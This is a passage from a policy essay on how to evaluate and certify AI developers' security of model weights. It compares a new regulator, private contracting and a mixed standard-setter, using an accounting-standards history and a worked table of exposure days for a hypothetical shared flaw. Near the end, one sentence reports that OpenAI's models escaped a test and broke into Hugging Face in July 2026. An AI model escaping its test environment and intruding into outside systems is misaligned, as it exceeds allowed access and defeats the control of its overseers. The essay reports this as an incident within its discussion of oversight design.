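The companies would have to give access to internal systems as well as released ones, which matters for preventing theft because a developer may never release its most valuable model. They could also lend engineers to build the shared tools. The article proposes scholarships and stable careers to make evaluation a profession in the long run, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

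In the podcast by Klonick and colleagues, Tabassi explains one reason for the separation. Once a test decides whether a developer can release a model, the developer has a reason to train for the test. If it knows the pass mark, it can also test the model privately and submit it only when it is sure to pass. Security tools have the same weakness. A developer that helped build the program that measures outgoing data would know which channels the program misses. Developers can reasonably pay for such tools, but evaluators should add their own secret tests.

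Duffy says in the podcast that evaluators should not decide the specifications either. That rule complicates the article's own example, because RAND is drafting the SL3 standard and so could not also evaluate developers against it. With so few experts available, a strict separation would waste some of them.

The article also favors certifying a developer's processes and monitoring them continuously over certifying one model on one day. This would suit the protection of weights, because an assessor could receive a weekly count of the people able to copy them and would not have to wait for the next yearly visit to learn that the number had doubled. The article advises any new standards body to say openly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

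Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy designed their system to test models, so it would need changes to cover theft. Penetration testers and data centre specialists would have to do much of the evaluation. The Center for Democracy & Technology could judge whether staff vetting respects employees' rights, but it could not search a network for ways to bypass its security. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also say little about penalties, so their design would still need someone to enforce it.

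### A standard without an agency

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, rejects a federal regulator altogether in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. He argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. He thinks an AI agency could never be independent because the president could dismiss its head at will.

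Gadinis would build on what the companies already do. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, and after one review it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that developers follow their own procedures, so he wants a written standard that developers must meet and auditors to check that they do.

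His model is accounting. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

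This history shows how a standard-setter can take an industry's money without letting the industry choose its members or decide their pay. SAFA could adopt the same rules. But the accounting board took 28 years to become independent, and it changed because the SEC withheld something the board wanted. A state government or a large customer could put similar pressure on SAFA by refusing its certificates until the founders gave up control. Illinois is well placed to try, since it already requires safety audits.

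The accounting board's independence also has limits. In October 2008, after pressure from European governments, it skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some of their assets. A standard-setter for AI would face similar pressure if a rule threatened to delay an important model.

The design also depends on government power. Accounting standards matter because securities law requires companies to publish audited accounts, and a legislature would have to create a similar duty for AI security before the standard had comparable force. If the SEC now answers to the president, the president could press it to stop recognising an accounting standard, though that would at least be more public than privately pressuring an agency head who fears dismissal.

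### One weakness at six developers

The encryption weaknesses of 2026 show how developers handle a shared problem today. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about them at once, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials about what to publish. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move to new encryption faster, according to *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24. The two companies set their own repair deadline, and the public accounts name no outsider who will check whether they meet it.

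A smaller, hypothetical weakness makes the designs easier to compare. Suppose six developers use the same device to cap outgoing data, and an assessor at one of them discovers that a maintenance command turns the cap off.

If a new body sets and enforces the standards alone, the assessor tells colleagues, who know from earlier visits that all six developers use the device. The body warns the developers the next day. Its writers then change the rule to require a device without the command, and its assessors check each repair. But the same organisation may have missed the command in earlier assessments, and nobody outside it checks whether the new rule is better.

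Suppose that, under pure contracting, three firms serve two developers each. The firm that found the flaw warns its own two clients. It would usually also tell the manufacturer, which could warn every customer. That would often work for a faulty product, but the client might forbid the firm from telling the manufacturer, and a weakness in how developers organise their work has no manufacturer. The other four developers might then wait about two months, as Irregular's clients did. There is no common rule to change, so each firm updates its own tests. The firm that found the flaw checks the repair if its client pays for another visit.

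In the mixed design, an independent standard-setter controls the text of the standard and assigns accredited firms to developers. The firms must report any serious weakness to a central warning service within three days. The service warns all six developers and the standard-setter, which replaces the relevant annex. A different firm, drawn at random, checks the repair. A government agency can order a developer to act.

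The last row of the table gives the total days that all six developers remain exposed, assuming each needs 14 days to repair the device after a warning.

| | New body | Contracting | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the flaw | All six developers after one day | Two developers after one day, four after 60 days | One developer after one day, five after four days |
| Who changes the rule | The body's own writers | Each firm changes its own tests | The independent standard-setter |
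| Who checks the repair | The body's own assessors | The firm that found the flaw, if paid to return | A second firm, drawn at random |
| Total days of exposure | 90 | 326 | 105 |

Almost all of the difference comes from how quickly the warning spreads. If the contractors had to warn every developer within four days, their total would fall from 326 to 102, and employing all the assessors in one body would then save very little time.

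That duty would have to cover weaknesses as well as incidents, because nobody has stolen anything when the assessor finds the command. Even incidents are hard to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. European law may be further ahead. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The paper also cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

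The table also assumes that every developer makes the repair. If one refused for six months after the discovery, the delay would add about 165 days of exposure to the new body's total, far more than the 15-day difference between the new body and the mixed design. Neither design could prevent this unless the new body, or the agency in the mixed design, had the power to compel the repair.
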